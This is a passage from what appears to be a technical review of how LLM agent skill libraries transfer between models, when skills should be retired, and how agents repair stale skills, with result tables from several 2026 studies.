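Gemini's library adds little to the case. On unfamiliar tasks it produced standard deviations above 30 points for both of the other readers, and the researchers draw no conclusions from those results. Gemini also did better on familiar tasks with gpt-oss's library than with its own. Its unaided score was higher than gpt-oss's, so by that measure this is an exception to the rule. (By the same measure Gemini would also be stronger than GPT-5.4, which suggests that unaided scores on this benchmark are a poor guide to general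 ability.)

GPT-5.4 scored only 1.7% unaided on unfamiliar tasks, which helps explain why even another model's library was so useful. Many of the skills record conventions of the test server, for example that times must include a time zone or that the final answer must have a certain form. Like the shop's refund rule, these are local facts that a stronger model still needs.

GPT-5.4's library also helped the other two models more on unfamiliar tasks than their own libraries did. It raised gpt-oss's score on these tasks from 56.3% to 77.8%, but lowered its score on familiar tasks by 12.8 points. A new model's library may therefore be worth giving to any older models still in use.

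This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the strongest models didn't extract the most useful skills. The results may differ because GRASP tests every edit. When gpt-oss accepted edits without the test, it scored between 40.1% and 63.5% on familiar tasks, compared with 88.8% for the full method.

Moll and colleagues argue that this test is what makes a library transferable. They gave Gemini and gpt-oss the libraries that GPT-5.4 had built with five other methods, and neither model scored above 35% on unfamiliar tasks with any of them. But those libraries had hardly helped GPT-5.4, which scored at most 16.7% on such tasks, so there was little to transfer. The team also moved them only from the stronger model to weaker ones, so it remains unknown how the other methods' libraries would fare after an upgrade.

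A skill library may lower performance if its owner changes the harness along with the model. Moll and colleagues also tested gpt-oss on FHIR-AgentBench, where agents query medical records through Python tools, using skill libraries from three other benchmarks. All three libraries lowered its score, by 3.2 to 5.8 points. The researchers explain that skills written for one way of calling tools led the agent to make malformed calls under another.

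### GraphSkillEvo: a small model's skills in a larger one

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GraphSkillEvo*, found a case where the stronger model performed no worse when it used a weaker model's skills. Their method divides a skill into general guidance, a set of named steps and several workflows. Each workflow states when to use it and lists its steps in order. A spreadsheet skill might have one workflow for filling a single cell and another for building a summary sheet. Both would end with the same step, which reopens and checks the file.

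GraphSkillEvo keeps four versions of a skill at a time. In each round, the model writes four more by revising one version based on its failures or by combining parts of two. The system tests each new version on a validation set and keeps the best four of the eight. After five rounds, it returns the version with the highest score.

The researchers developed skills with GPT-5.4-nano, which both attempted the tasks and revised the skills, and then gave the finished skills to the full GPT-5.4. They did the same with SkillOpt, which makes a few tested edits to a single document. The three benchmarks cover questions about supplied text (SearchQA), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) and questions about scanned documents (DocVQA).

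| Benchmark | Method | GPT-5.4 without a skill | With a skill developed on GPT-5.4 | With a skill developed on GPT-5.4-nano | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | SkillOpt | 77.50% | 82.21% | 83.92% | 136% |
| SearchQA | GraphSkillEvo | 77.50% | 83.80% | 84.07% | 104% |
| SpreadsheetBench | SkillOpt | 39.16% | 64.87% | 53.21% | 55% |
| SpreadsheetBench | GraphSkillEvo | 39.16% | 69.40% | 71.78% | 108% |
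| DocVQA | SkillOpt | 79.05% | 89.30% | 89.30% | 100% |
| DocVQA | GraphSkillEvo | 79.05% | 90.37% | 89.83% | 95% |

On spreadsheets, GraphSkillEvo's transferred skill beat the one developed on GPT-5.4 itself by 2.4 points, or about seven of the 280 test tasks. That gap is too small to show that the weaker model writes better skills. When Sun and colleagues repeated the whole process five times with GPT-5.4-nano both writing and using the skill, the spreadsheet scores ranged from 46.1% to 63.6%. A safer conclusion is that the two skills worked about equally well.

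SkillOpt's 53.21% is the clear exception in the table. With the SkillOpt skill, GPT-5.4 scored only 3 points higher than GPT-5.4-nano had with a skill from the same method.

### Why one kind of skill transferred better

SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill was weaker than GraphSkillEvo's before either was transferred, and it also seems to have transferred less well. GPT-5.4-nano scored 60.7% with GraphSkillEvo's skill and 50.1% with SkillOpt's, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference grew to 18.6 points when GPT-5.4 used the same skills.

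The layout of the skill probably accounts for little of this. When Sun and colleagues removed the workflows from GraphSkillEvo's skills but kept the guidance and the text of each step, GPT-5.4-nano's spreadsheet score fell by only 2.5 points. They didn't repeat this test with GPT-5.4, but a stronger model should need the explicit order of steps less.

The breadth of the content is a more likely explanation. SkillOpt's few edits each respond to the target model's own results. GraphSkillEvo's published spreadsheet skill covers the whole job in 16 steps, from inspecting the workbook to checking the saved file. In several places it advises writing final values instead of formulas. Huang and colleagues found that skills corrected GPT-5.4's habit of writing formulas. The two models had similar unaided scores on spreadsheets, 35.1% and 39.2%, so they may well share this weakness. If they do, a skill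 that corrects it for the small model would also correct it for the large one.

GRASP's libraries are more like SkillOpt's documents in this respect. They consist of a few rules, each prompted by a mistake made by the model that wrote the library, so gpt-oss's library won't cover mistakes that only GPT-5.4 makes. This would explain why both methods retained between half and two-thirds of the gain in these cases. It doesn't explain why SkillOpt's skills transferred without loss on the other two benchmarks, although the gains there were smaller and the tasks less procedural.

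The kind of test also matters. Sun and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same benchmark, whereas GRASP's clearest loss was on types of task that the model writing the skills had never seen. A weaker model may find rules that work for familiar tasks but are too narrow for new ones.

SkillOpt's results in the two directions fit the idea that strong models fill in steps missing from a skill. Yang and colleagues report that a spreadsheet skill developed on GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by only 3.0 points. Sun and colleagues report that a skill transferred from GPT-5.4-nano to GPT-5.4 added 14.1 points. The two studies used separate runs and possibly different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

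*WikiSkill* (2026) provides further evidence that skills written by weaker models are not always worse. On a benchmark of multiple-choice math questions, Gemma-4-31B scored 33.9% without skills and 56.7% with its own. It scored 73.1% with skills from the much smaller Qwen-3.5-4B, almost the same as the 73.7% it reached with skills from Qwen-3.6-27B. Gemini-3.5-Flash also rose from 33.0% to 67.5% with Qwen-3.5-4B's skills. A model can evidently be good at using skills in a subject without being good at writing them.

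### SKILL-DISCO: from GPT-4o to GPT-5

None of these pairs is a model and its successor. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because two GPT-5 models used a library that GPT-4o had made.

SKILL-DISCO looks for procedures that recur across many successful trajectories. In household tasks, for example, an agent may search two drawers, a desk and a bed before finding a book in one trajectory, and two shelves and two drawers before finding a mug in another. The system rewrites the trajectories as programs and groups the parts that share a structure, which here is a loop that visits each place, opens it if possible, and stops when it finds the object. A model then turns the structure into a Python function, which the system keeps only if it works on further tasks.

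The final libraries contained five functions for the household tasks in ALFWorld and 20 for the websites in WebArena. Guo and colleagues gave them unchanged to GPT-4o and five other models. They counted the tasks each model completed and the turns it took. A turn is one decision by the agent, but a single function call can carry out dozens of actions. Each cell gives the result without the library and then with it.

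| Reader model | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld turns | WebArena success | WebArena turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (author) | 96.3%, 99.3% | 3.6, 3.2 | 23.9%, 29.1% | 5.9, 5.1 |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0%, 98.5% | 4.7, 3.0 | 32.5%, 37.0% | 5.3, 4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8%, 98.5% | 4.9, 3.3 | 32.5%, 33.7% | 5.4, 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6%, 94.8% | 7.1, 4.4 | 18.0%, 18.0% | 7.7, 7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5%, 98.5% | 10.8, 3.4 | 21.2%, 23.9% | 6.8, 6.0 |
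| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2%, 91.0% | 9.0, 5.0 | 10.1%, 18.7% | 8.6, 6.8 |

On ALFWorld, both GPT-5 models gained more from the library than GPT-4o did, but they had more room to improve because they were slightly weaker at these tasks without it. GPT-4o completed 96.3% of the 134 tasks unaided, and the library raised its score by 3 points, or four tasks.

The WebArena experiment is more like a normal model upgrade. GPT-5-chat's unaided score was 8.6 points higher than GPT-4o's, and the library still added 4.5 points, compared with 5.2 for GPT-4o, which wrote it. GPT-5-mini had the same unaided score as GPT-5-chat but gained only 1.2 points, about five tasks out of 406. Both gains are too small to be certain from one set of results.

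Every model took fewer turns on both benchmarks, including those whose success rate barely changed. GPT-5-mini took about 10% fewer turns on WebArena, and GPT-4o-mini took 8% fewer without completing any more tasks overall. A library owner who looks only at success rates might remove a function that still saves the new model turns.

Fewer turns don't always save money, however. For GPT-4o on WebArena, the library cut turns by 13% but raised the average cost per task by 5.5%.

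The small Qwen models had the largest gains in success on ALFWorld. With the library, Qwen3.5-9B came within a point of GPT-4o's aided score.

Guo and colleagues didn't have the GPT-5 models build libraries of their own, so we can't calculate the retained gain.

### Google's test across Gemini generations

A test by Google addresses a narrower question, whether newer models make better use of the same skill. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a skill that people at Google wrote for programmers who use the Gemini models. Google had replaced its software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries through which programs call the models, but models trained on older material kept using the old SDKs. The skill lists the current models and SDKs, gives short code samples, and links to the documentation.

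The team ran 117 prompts that ask for Python or TypeScript code, with and without the skill. A response failed if it used an old SDK. Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash each passed 6.8% of the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at least 95% in every category of prompt, and the 3.0 models also did very well. The older 2.5 series improved much less, and Schmid and McDonald attribute the difference to the newer models' stronger reasoning.

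This result compares model generations directly, and it runs against the expectation that newer models need skills less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher score without the skill suggests that it had already learned some of what the skill contains, and so had less to gain than the 3.0 models. But the 3 series used the skill far more effectively than the 2.5 series did, and with this skill that mattered more than having less room to improve.

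The skill's text may not account for the whole gain, because the run with the skill also gave the model a tool for downloading documentation, which the plain run lacked. The pass rule checks which SDK a response uses, and the post mentions no test of whether the code works.

A skill like this helps only while it is current. The public copy of the *Gemini API Development Skill* on skills.sh, which may differ from the version Google tested, opens with rules that "override your training data". These rules help when the model's knowledge is older than the skill. If Google changes its SDKs again and a later model learns about the change in training, an old copy could lead that model back to outdated code. Schmid and McDonald warn that old copies could end up doing more harm than good, because users have to update them by hand. A model that follows skills more faithfully would be more affected.

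### Which comparisons involve a new generation

The studies stand in for an upgrade in different ways, and the table separates differences of generation from those of size and vendor.

| Study | Author and reader | Main difference | Did the reader also use skills of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b to GPT-5.4 | Separate model lines from one company | Yes |
| Moll and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.4 | Vendor and size | Yes |
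| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.4-nano to GPT-5.4 | Size, within one generation | Yes |
| *WikiSkill* | Qwen-3.5-4B to Gemma-4-31B | Vendor and size | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5-chat | Generation | No |
| Schmid and McDonald | People to Gemini 2.5, 3.0 and 3.1 | Generation of the reader | No |

Some experiments compare transferred skills with skills the receiving model made itself, but in each of them the two models differ in size, vendor or model line. The two experiments that transfer skills between successive generations lack this comparison. The pairs of successive models in SkillsBench have the same limitation, because people selected the skills and the models didn't make their own from experience. These studies therefore show that skills can remain useful across a generation, but not how much of the possible gain survives.

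Experiments that transfer skills between models of different sizes or from different vendors could misjudge how well skills carry over to a model's successor. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4 belong to one generation and may share much of their training, so they probably make more of the same mistakes than a model and its successor would, which would make the small model's skills transfer unusually well. Models from different vendors may have less in common than two releases from one company, which could make a real upgrade look harder than it is. A direct test would have GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat each build a library from the same training tasks, then test GPT-5-chat on new tasks with each library.

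## Experiments that take skills away to see whether the model still needs them

An owner who moves a library to a new model also has to decide which skills to remove, since unneeded skills waste tokens and can interfere with the model's work. Running the model with and without each skill shows which ones make a difference on the test tasks. A skill may make no difference because the model has internalized it or because the tasks don't cover it, so this result alone doesn't justify retiring the skill.

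### Why a gain of zero is ambiguous

A skill with zero gain can be either internalized or uncovered. Suppose a new model tries to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet ten times with a skill and ten times without it, and passes nine times in each condition. The model has internalized the skill, so the owner can retire it. The same model then tries to match a shop's accounts to its bank statements, using a different skill, and passes one time in ten with or without it. This skill is uncovered, and the owner should repair or replace it.

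A rule that retires skills when the gain is close to zero removes both the internalized skill and the uncovered one. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues prove that no rule based on the gain alone can separate the two. The proof covers any measure of gain that equals zero whenever the aided and unaided scores are equal, such as their difference or the logarithm of their ratio. Such a measure is zero whether both scores are 0.9 or both are 0.1, so a rule based on it must either retire both skills or keep both, even though only the internalized one should be retired.

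More runs give a better estimate of how much a skill raises the pass rate, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether the model can do the task. Suppose the rule retires a skill when the pass rates with and without it differ by less than 10 percentage points. With three runs in each condition, this happens only when the numbers of passes are equal. If the true pass rate is 90% in both conditions, the rule will retire the skill about 59% of the time with three runs in each and about 97% of the time with 100. These probabilities are the same if the true pass rate is 10% in both conditions.

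Wang and colleagues ran 83 SkillsBench tasks with and without skills retrieved automatically from a public collection, using two Qwen models in two harnesses. Both runs failed in 77% of the comparisons and both passed in only 6%, so a gain of zero usually meant that the model failed even with the skills, not that it could already do the task without them.

Their alternative is to retire a skill for a given model when the model's unaided score, U, is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A retired skill stays in the library for other models. If the score is accurate, this rule won't retire an uncovered skill, because the model does badly without it.

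### Testing whether a model has internalized a skill

Skills in public libraries rarely come with tasks that test them, so Wang and colleagues created some. They drew 3,000 skills at random from a public collection and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write a task for each. Each task states a goal but leaves out the information the skill supplies. For the shop's sales skill, the task might be to calculate monthly totals, with no mention that refunds appear as positive amounts.

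Each task has a hidden checklist, usually with ten items. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, selects the items that require information from the skill. For example, "the totals subtract refunds" would count towards U, but "the output file exists" would not.

The main test model was Qwen3.6-27B. If it passed more than half of a task's checklist on a first attempt without the skill, the generator wrote a new task, and the researchers dropped the skill if that task was also too easy. They also dropped skills whose tasks were impossible as written. This left 1,251 skills with complete runs. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted the same tasks. All four models have publicly available weights. Each model made three attempts without the skill and two or three with it.

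A high unaided score can still mean that the task was too easy. If the sales export in the example contained no refunds, a model could get every total right without knowing the refund rule. The researchers therefore trust a high score only if the skill raises another model's score on the same items by more than 0.1, which is evidence that the items test something the skill teaches.

Of the 1,165 skills with usable scores, 844 passed this check. Of the skills on which Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 unaided, only 52.6% passed, so nearly half of the apparent internalization could have come from easy tasks. However, some of the rejected skills may really be internalized, because a skill that all four models have mastered would also fail. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend including a weaker model.

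### What the two rules remove

The researchers compared their rule with one from ASSAY, a method for curating skill libraries. The ASSAY rule retires a skill when its gain is within 0.10 of zero. The table shows how many of the 844 skills each rule would retire for Qwen3.6-27B.

| State of the skill | Unaided and aided scores | Skills | Retired by the gain rule | Retired when U ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
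| Internalized | Both at least 0.7 | 271 | 166 | 209 |
| Works | U below 0.4, A at least 0.7 | 198 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncovered | Both below 0.4 | 73 | 42 | 0 |
| Harmful | U at least 0.7, A below 0.4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| In between | Any other combination | 295 | 27 | 8 |

The gain rule retired 57.5% of the uncovered skills. This tests a simplified version of ASSAY's rule. ASSAY itself averages the gain over several tasks and first rewrites skills whose effect varies widely between them. The unaided rule retired none of the uncovered skills, but this is true by definition, since they have U below 0.4 and the rule requires U of at least 0.8.

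A fairer comparison uses two tasks for the same skill, one to decide whether to retire it and the other to determine its state. Wang and colleagues could do this for 124 skills, which gave 29 decisions about skills that were uncovered on the other task. The gain rule retired the skill in 45% of these decisions and the unaided rule in 14%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 to 52 points, so the unaided rule appears safer, but it's unclear by how much.

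The gain rule also largely avoids the problem if it retires a skill only when the gain is small and A is at least 0.7. With that added condition, it removes none of the 73 uncovered skills, and 7% in the two-task comparison. A rule therefore has to include some measure of how well the model performs, but it doesn't have to rely on U alone.

The choice between these two rules depends on whether the owner cares more about getting the highest possible score or shrinking a crowded library. The unaided rule retired 39 internalized skills that still raised the model's score by at least 0.1.

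### How far to trust a verdict

The unaided score is fairly stable when the same task is repeated. The average of three runs has a reliability of 0.90, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Reliability drops to 0.41 when a different task for the same skill replaces the original, and it is only 0.15 for the gain, which is the aided score minus the unaided score. The gain is less reliable because the two scores tend to rise and fall together from skill to skill, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the consistent variation and leaves the noise.

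When the number of runs is limited, testing a skill on more tasks is better than repeating the same task. Wang and colleagues estimate that three runs of a single task would give the wrong verdict for 16.1% of skills, compared with 11.4% for one run on each of three tasks. Their procedure adds two more tasks when U is within 0.2 of the threshold.

The scores also depend on a model's judgement, because no program checks the checklist items. Qwen3.6-27B judged every run, including its own. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash rescored 444 of Qwen's unaided runs, the two judges agreed 91.4% of the time on whether to retire the skill, and their disagreements were split almost evenly. The comparison shows no sign that Qwen favoured itself, but DeepSeek had written the tasks, so it was not fully independent either.

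Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 99 items from skills near the threshold and found a different bias. Of the full marks it could assess, 9% had no support in the evidence, or 15% when it also counted criteria that the model had only partly met. Wang and colleagues estimate that such errors raise U near the threshold by about 0.1, so a reported 0.8 may be closer to 0.7. This is a reason to make retirement easy to reverse.

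### Verdicts for different models and successive releases

The unaided rule gave different verdicts for any two of the four models on 14% to 23% of skills, which is the most important result for an owner changing models. Noise between runs would change a single model's verdict on only 5% to 9% of skills. On 37% of skills, the four models did not all receive the same verdict.

These conflicts arise because the models differ in which skills they can do without, not because one model is better at everything. Their average scores were very similar, and adjusting the threshold for each model wouldn't remove the disagreement. Between 19% and 32% of the skills that a rule would retire for one model worked for another, meaning that the other model failed without the skill and succeeded with it.

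Some of this variation may come from the tasks. For most skills, every model attempted the same single task. Some skills had a second task, and switching to it changed the verdict for about a quarter of those skills. Two models that differ on one task might agree on another that needs the same skill.

Two of the models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, are successive releases of the same size, which makes them the closest match to an upgrade. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate figure for this pair, but the range of 14% to 23% covers every pair, so at least 14% of the verdicts changed from one release to the next. Separate results for each model show how the rules behaved:

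| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that passed the check with other models | 844 | 836 |
| Share of these that were uncovered | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Uncovered skills retired by the gain rule | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| Internalized skills retired by the gain rule | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Internalized skills retired when U ≥ 0.8 | 77.1% | 80.8% |

The newer model had more uncovered skills, even though the researchers had selected tasks that were hard for the older one. The two sets of skills differ slightly, so this doesn't prove that the newer model lost abilities, but it also doesn't support the assumption that a new release can do everything its predecessor could and more.

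An owner would also want to know how many skills the older model needed but the newer one doesn't, and how many only the newer one needs. Wang and colleagues have released the item scores for all four models, so someone could calculate both numbers. Testing a further model costs 61% less than labelling the library from scratch, because it can reuse the tasks and the evidence from other models.

### Deleting skills from SkillsBench

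Results on specially written tasks may not predict what happens in other work, so Wang and colleagues also deleted skills from SkillsBench and reran its tasks. They wrote a test task for each of the benchmark's 200 skills, then discarded the test tasks that gave away an answer, couldn't be scored or failed the check with other models. That left 59 skills. Wang and colleagues applied each rule to these skills to select which to retire for Qwen3.6-27B. The model then attempted the affected SkillsBench tasks at least five times without the retired skills.

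| Skills deleted | Number | Average points lost over 81 tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the unaided rule | 18 | −0.2 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Chosen by the gain rule | 31 | 0.6 | −1.7 to 3.1 |
| All skills | Entire library | 19.1 | 11.3 to 27.0 |

Deleting all the skills lowered the benchmark score by 19.1 points, so the benchmark can detect the loss of useful skills. The score showed no detectable drop when only the 18 skills chosen by the unaided rule were deleted.

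This result is less reassuring for individual tasks. The 18 skills belonged to only 17 of the 81 tasks, and the other 64 count as zero loss. The experiment cannot rule out an average loss of 2.4 points over all 81 tasks, which would mean a loss of about 11 points on each of the 17 affected tasks.

It also found no difference between the two rules, although they had only 10 retired skills in common. Of the gain rule's 31 retirements, 28 involved test tasks on which no run had passed every item, with or without the skill. The version of the rule used here counted only complete passes, so the score was zero in both conditions and the rule retired the skill. With partial marks, the model scored 0.555 on average without these 28 skills and did better with them. By that measure the model had not internalized them, yet removing all 31 skills caused no detectable drop in the benchmark score.

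A deletion test with the same model is poorly suited to showing why uncovered skills matter. These skills add little or nothing to that model's score, so deleting them should barely lower it. The harm comes later, because retiring a skill suggests that the model has an ability it lacks, so nobody repairs the skill and the model never gets a version that works. Wang and colleagues include this harm in their definition of a correct verdict but don't measure it. Their case for the unaided rule therefore rests on the accuracy of its verdicts, and the benchmark results show no advantage in task performance.

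### Skills that begin to interfere during training

*Beyond Gain* measures each model at one point in time, whereas *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows skills while a model improves. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model practised household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping on a simulated website called WebShop, and answering questions with a search engine. During each attempt, its context included up to six skills from a library.

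SkillForge calculates each skill's success rate from all attempts in which the model had that skill. A new skill starts on trial and becomes active after 10 uses. It becomes stable if its success rate reaches at least 70% over 30 or more uses. A stable skill becomes active again if its rate falls below 50%. SkillForge retires an active skill if its rate falls below 40% after 20 uses, or after 50 uses if the skill came from the original library. It reviews the library every 10 training steps and also has another model rewrite some middling skills.

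Ge and colleagues collected 318 skill retirements across this and earlier training runs. In 57.2% of them, the skill had once been stable. They call this pattern delayed obsolescence, in which a skill helps at first but hinders the model as it improves.

Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the decline, because a skill that became stable with 21 successes in 30 uses would need 23 failures in a row before its overall success rate fell below 40%. But the success rate also depends on which tasks come up and which other skills are used with it. Repeating the experiment with estimates of each skill's separate contribution left 93% of the retirement decisions unchanged, so the other skills probably account for little of the decline.

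Two people then classified the retired skills by what was wrong with them. They found that 74.5% of the skills imposed too rigid an order of steps and 9.4% were too specific. One ALFWorld skill told the model to find and pick up the target object before going to any furniture, which fails when the model has to find a lamp first. Ge and colleagues present this skill as a failed rewrite, so it is an example of the fault but not of how the fault develops gradually. A fixed sequence might well help a weak model that tends to wander, but later stop a better model from adapting to the situation.

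The classifiers labeled only 10 of the 318 skills (3.1%) as redundant because the model no longer needed them. From this, Ge and colleagues conclude that the retired skills had become misleading rather than unnecessary. That seems fair for the skills they retired, but it doesn't show that internalization was rare. An unnecessary but harmless skill would appear in mostly successful attempts, and its high success rate would keep it from being retired. At the end of training, 220 of the 280 remaining skills were stable, and the experiment didn't test how many of those the model could do without.

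Retiring skills helped only slightly. Without retirement or a limit on the size of the library, the success rate fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, from 78.4% to 75.9% on WebShop and from 48.7% to 47.9% on the search questions. Each figure comes from a single training run, and another run could differ by as much.

This training also differs from a normal upgrade because the model was trained on the same kinds of task with the skills available, whereas a newly released model has usually not been trained with its owner's library. Researchers could test for delayed obsolescence directly by taking an early and a late version of the model and comparing each version's scores with and without the same skill.

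### Rules that look only at results with the skill

SkillForge's rule never compares an agent's performance with and without a skill. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, use a similar rule for a library that keeps growing while the model stays the same. They define library drift as a decline in which accumulated skills make an agent perform worse than it would with none. As the library grows, poor or outdated skills crowd out better ones, and the agent fails more often with no error message pointing to the cause.

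The system had Claude Opus 4.7 write skills over 100 rounds, based on its failures at short Python problems. It retired a skill after at least 100 uses if the success rate was 45% or lower, and it limited the library to 50 active skills. On 40 separate problems, the pass rate rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% over the last ten rounds.

A stricter version could retire a skill after only 20 uses if its successes no longer outnumbered its failures. It ended with two active skills and a pass rate 1.9 points below where it began. Zhang and colleagues blame decisions made on too little evidence, but the stricter threshold may matter just as much. The model solved less than a third of these problems unaided, so the system would have retired even a very useful skill that raised the pass rate to 45%.

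The standard version has the same weakness. Suppose a skill raises the pass rate on hard problems from 26% to 40%. After 100 uses it has 40 successes and 60 failures, so the system retires it despite the gain of 14 percentage points. The system would keep a skill that lowers the pass rate on easy problems from 95% to 60%. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the system, proves that performance cannot fall far below the level without skills, but the proof assumes that the rule's score accurately estimates the gain over using no skill, which it generally doesn't.

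The experiments also provide little direct evidence of how much retirement helped, because none of the eight system variants tested simply turned retirement off.

*SkillOps* (2026) treats retiring skills as part of general maintenance, along with merging and repairing them. According to Wang and colleagues, it retires a poorly performing skill only if the library also contains a duplicate. The table shows what each rule would do, given enough uses, with the two skills from the start of this section. The model passes 90% of attempts at one skill's task and 10% at the other's, with or without the skill.

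| Rule | Internalized skill (90% in both conditions) | Uncovered skill (10% in both conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain within 0.10 of zero | Retires | Retires |
| Zhang and colleagues: success rate of 45% or lower with the skill | Keeps | Retires |
| Ge and colleagues: success rate below 40% with the skill | Keeps | Retires |
| *SkillOps*: poor results with the skill, and a duplicate exists | Keeps | Retires only if there is a duplicate |
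| Wang and colleagues: U of at least 0.8, and another model gains | Retires if another model gains | Keeps and flags for repair |

Retirement rules based only on results with the skill can remove misleading instructions, but they cannot find skills that a new model has made unnecessary. The rules also need fresh evidence after an upgrade, because the old model's successes and failures may not apply to the new one. If each skill must be used at least 100 times before it can be considered for retirement, a library of 50 skills would need 5,000 uses before all of them could be considered.

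An overly generous judge can cause opposite errors under the two kinds of retirement rule. *The Blind Curator* (2026) warns that when an agent relies on seeing its skills fail, a biased judge can stop bad skills from being retired without anyone noticing, because skills appear to work when the judge passes failed attempts. Under the unaided rule, the same generosity raises U, so the owner may retire a skill that the new model still needs. The Ratchet system keeps retired skills and their records so that it can reinstate them, which would be a useful precaution under either rule.

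## Experiments in repairing and rewriting skills

Suppose an agent starts reporting the wrong monthly sales for a shop soon after a model upgrade. The export may have changed so that refunds now appear as negative amounts, and the skill's instruction to subtract them adds them instead. Or the export may be unchanged, and the new model may be skipping the refund rule and totalling the table its own way. In both cases, the total is sales plus refunds instead of sales minus refunds.

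The two causes need different repairs. If the export has changed, the refund rule is wrong for every model and the owner has to correct it. If only the model has changed, the rule is still right but needs wording that the new model will follow. A wrong diagnosis can make things worse, because emphasizing an outdated rule makes the model follow it more closely.

The owner can find out by running the old model with the same skill on the new export. If it also gets the wrong total, the export has changed. If the old model is no longer available, the owner can run the new model on a saved copy of an old export. A wrong total on that copy suggests that the new model is the cause.

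### Repairing skills after a software release

*Repo2Skill-Evo* also tested whether agents could repair skills after a software release made some of the guidance stale. It selected 105 such releases. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 drafted skills for the old version, and an expert picked the better set and corrected it. An agent then received those skills and the official patch, which lists every line of code the release changed, and had 50 turns to update the skills.

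The skill sets contained 12,217 stale lines in all, and a single change could affect lines in several places. Flask, a tool for building websites, dropped the `FLASK_ENV` setting and the features attached to it between versions 2.2.5 and 2.3.0. One skill relied on them in a reference table, its written instructions and a script, and the agent had to find all three.

The researchers scored each repair on two measures. Recall is the share of stale lines that the agent removed or revised. Precision is the share of the lines it changed that really were stale. If 100 lines are stale and an agent changes 80 lines, 60 of them stale, its recall is 60% and its precision 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

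F1 = 2 × stale lines changed / (all stale lines + all lines changed) = 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) ≈ 67%

| Agent's model | F1 | Lines changed for each stale line | Changed lines that were not stale | Runs that ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 1.01 | 24.0% | 1.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 1.01 | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 2.84 | 44.3% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.0% | 0.60 | 28.6% | 47.3% |
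| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 0.42 | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 0.30 | 22.7% | 68.6% |

The agents failed by changing either too much or too little. GPT-5.4 caught the most stale content, 74.6% of it, but it rewrote so much that nearly half of its changes were unnecessary. MiniMax-M2.5 caught only 22.6%, and in a fifth of its runs it changed no existing lines. Unnecessary edits may be the lesser problem, because a harmless rewording lowers the score as much as the loss of good advice.

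Finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. On 20 of the hardest releases, the researchers told the agents which skill files contained stale lines. This raised the average F1 from 32.8% to 45.0%, but the best agent still reached only 62.3%.

A high F1 doesn't show that the repaired skill works, since an agent gets credit for changing a stale line even if the replacement is wrong. Two models also judged whether the updated skills described the new version's interface correctly, and both gave Opus 4.6's updates an average of 1.38 out of 2, but nobody reran the repaired skills on tasks.

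Deleting a stale skill may sometimes be a reasonable alternative to repairing it. In a side experiment with ten tasks, people scored GPT-5.4's work at 5.9 out of 10 when it had neither skills nor the project's source code. It scored 8.7 with up-to-date skills, 8.6 with the source code and 9.0 with both. An agent that can read the current code therefore does nearly as well without the skill, though reading the code took five times as many tokens.

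### Learning from earlier revisions

Public collections record how people have revised skills, and an automatic method can learn from those records. *VCE-Skill* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared maintainers' revisions with the edits that methods such as SkillOpt make in response to trajectories. In two subject areas, 93% and 95% of the automatic edits changed the written instructions, while maintainers spread their changes more widely over the parts of a skill.

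VCE-Skill has a model break the difference between two successive versions of a skill into separate changes, noting which part changed, how and why. The model then summarises these changes as general lessons, leaving out the details of the original project. When a method such as SkillOpt proposes edits based on an agent's failures, VCE-Skill combines them with the lessons that seem relevant. If an edit based mainly on the lessons raises the score on a validation set, the lessons get more weight in the next round.

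Adding the lessons to three existing methods raised average scores by 3.2 to 5.0 points across four models and five benchmarks. The summarising step mattered, as all four models did worse than with SkillOpt alone when they received raw version differences instead of lessons.

The software in these benchmarks stayed the same, so the results don't show that past revisions help an agent repair a skill after a release. They say more about changing the reader. Chen and colleagues developed skills on Qwen3.5-27B and gave them to three models that all had higher unaided scores. They had also developed skills on each of those models, which makes it possible to calculate the retained gain:

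| Reader model | No skill | SkillOpt: own skills, Qwen's skills | Retained gain | SkillOpt with lessons: own skills, Qwen's skills | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2 | 67.1, 64.2 | 77% | 70.8, 70.2 | 96% |
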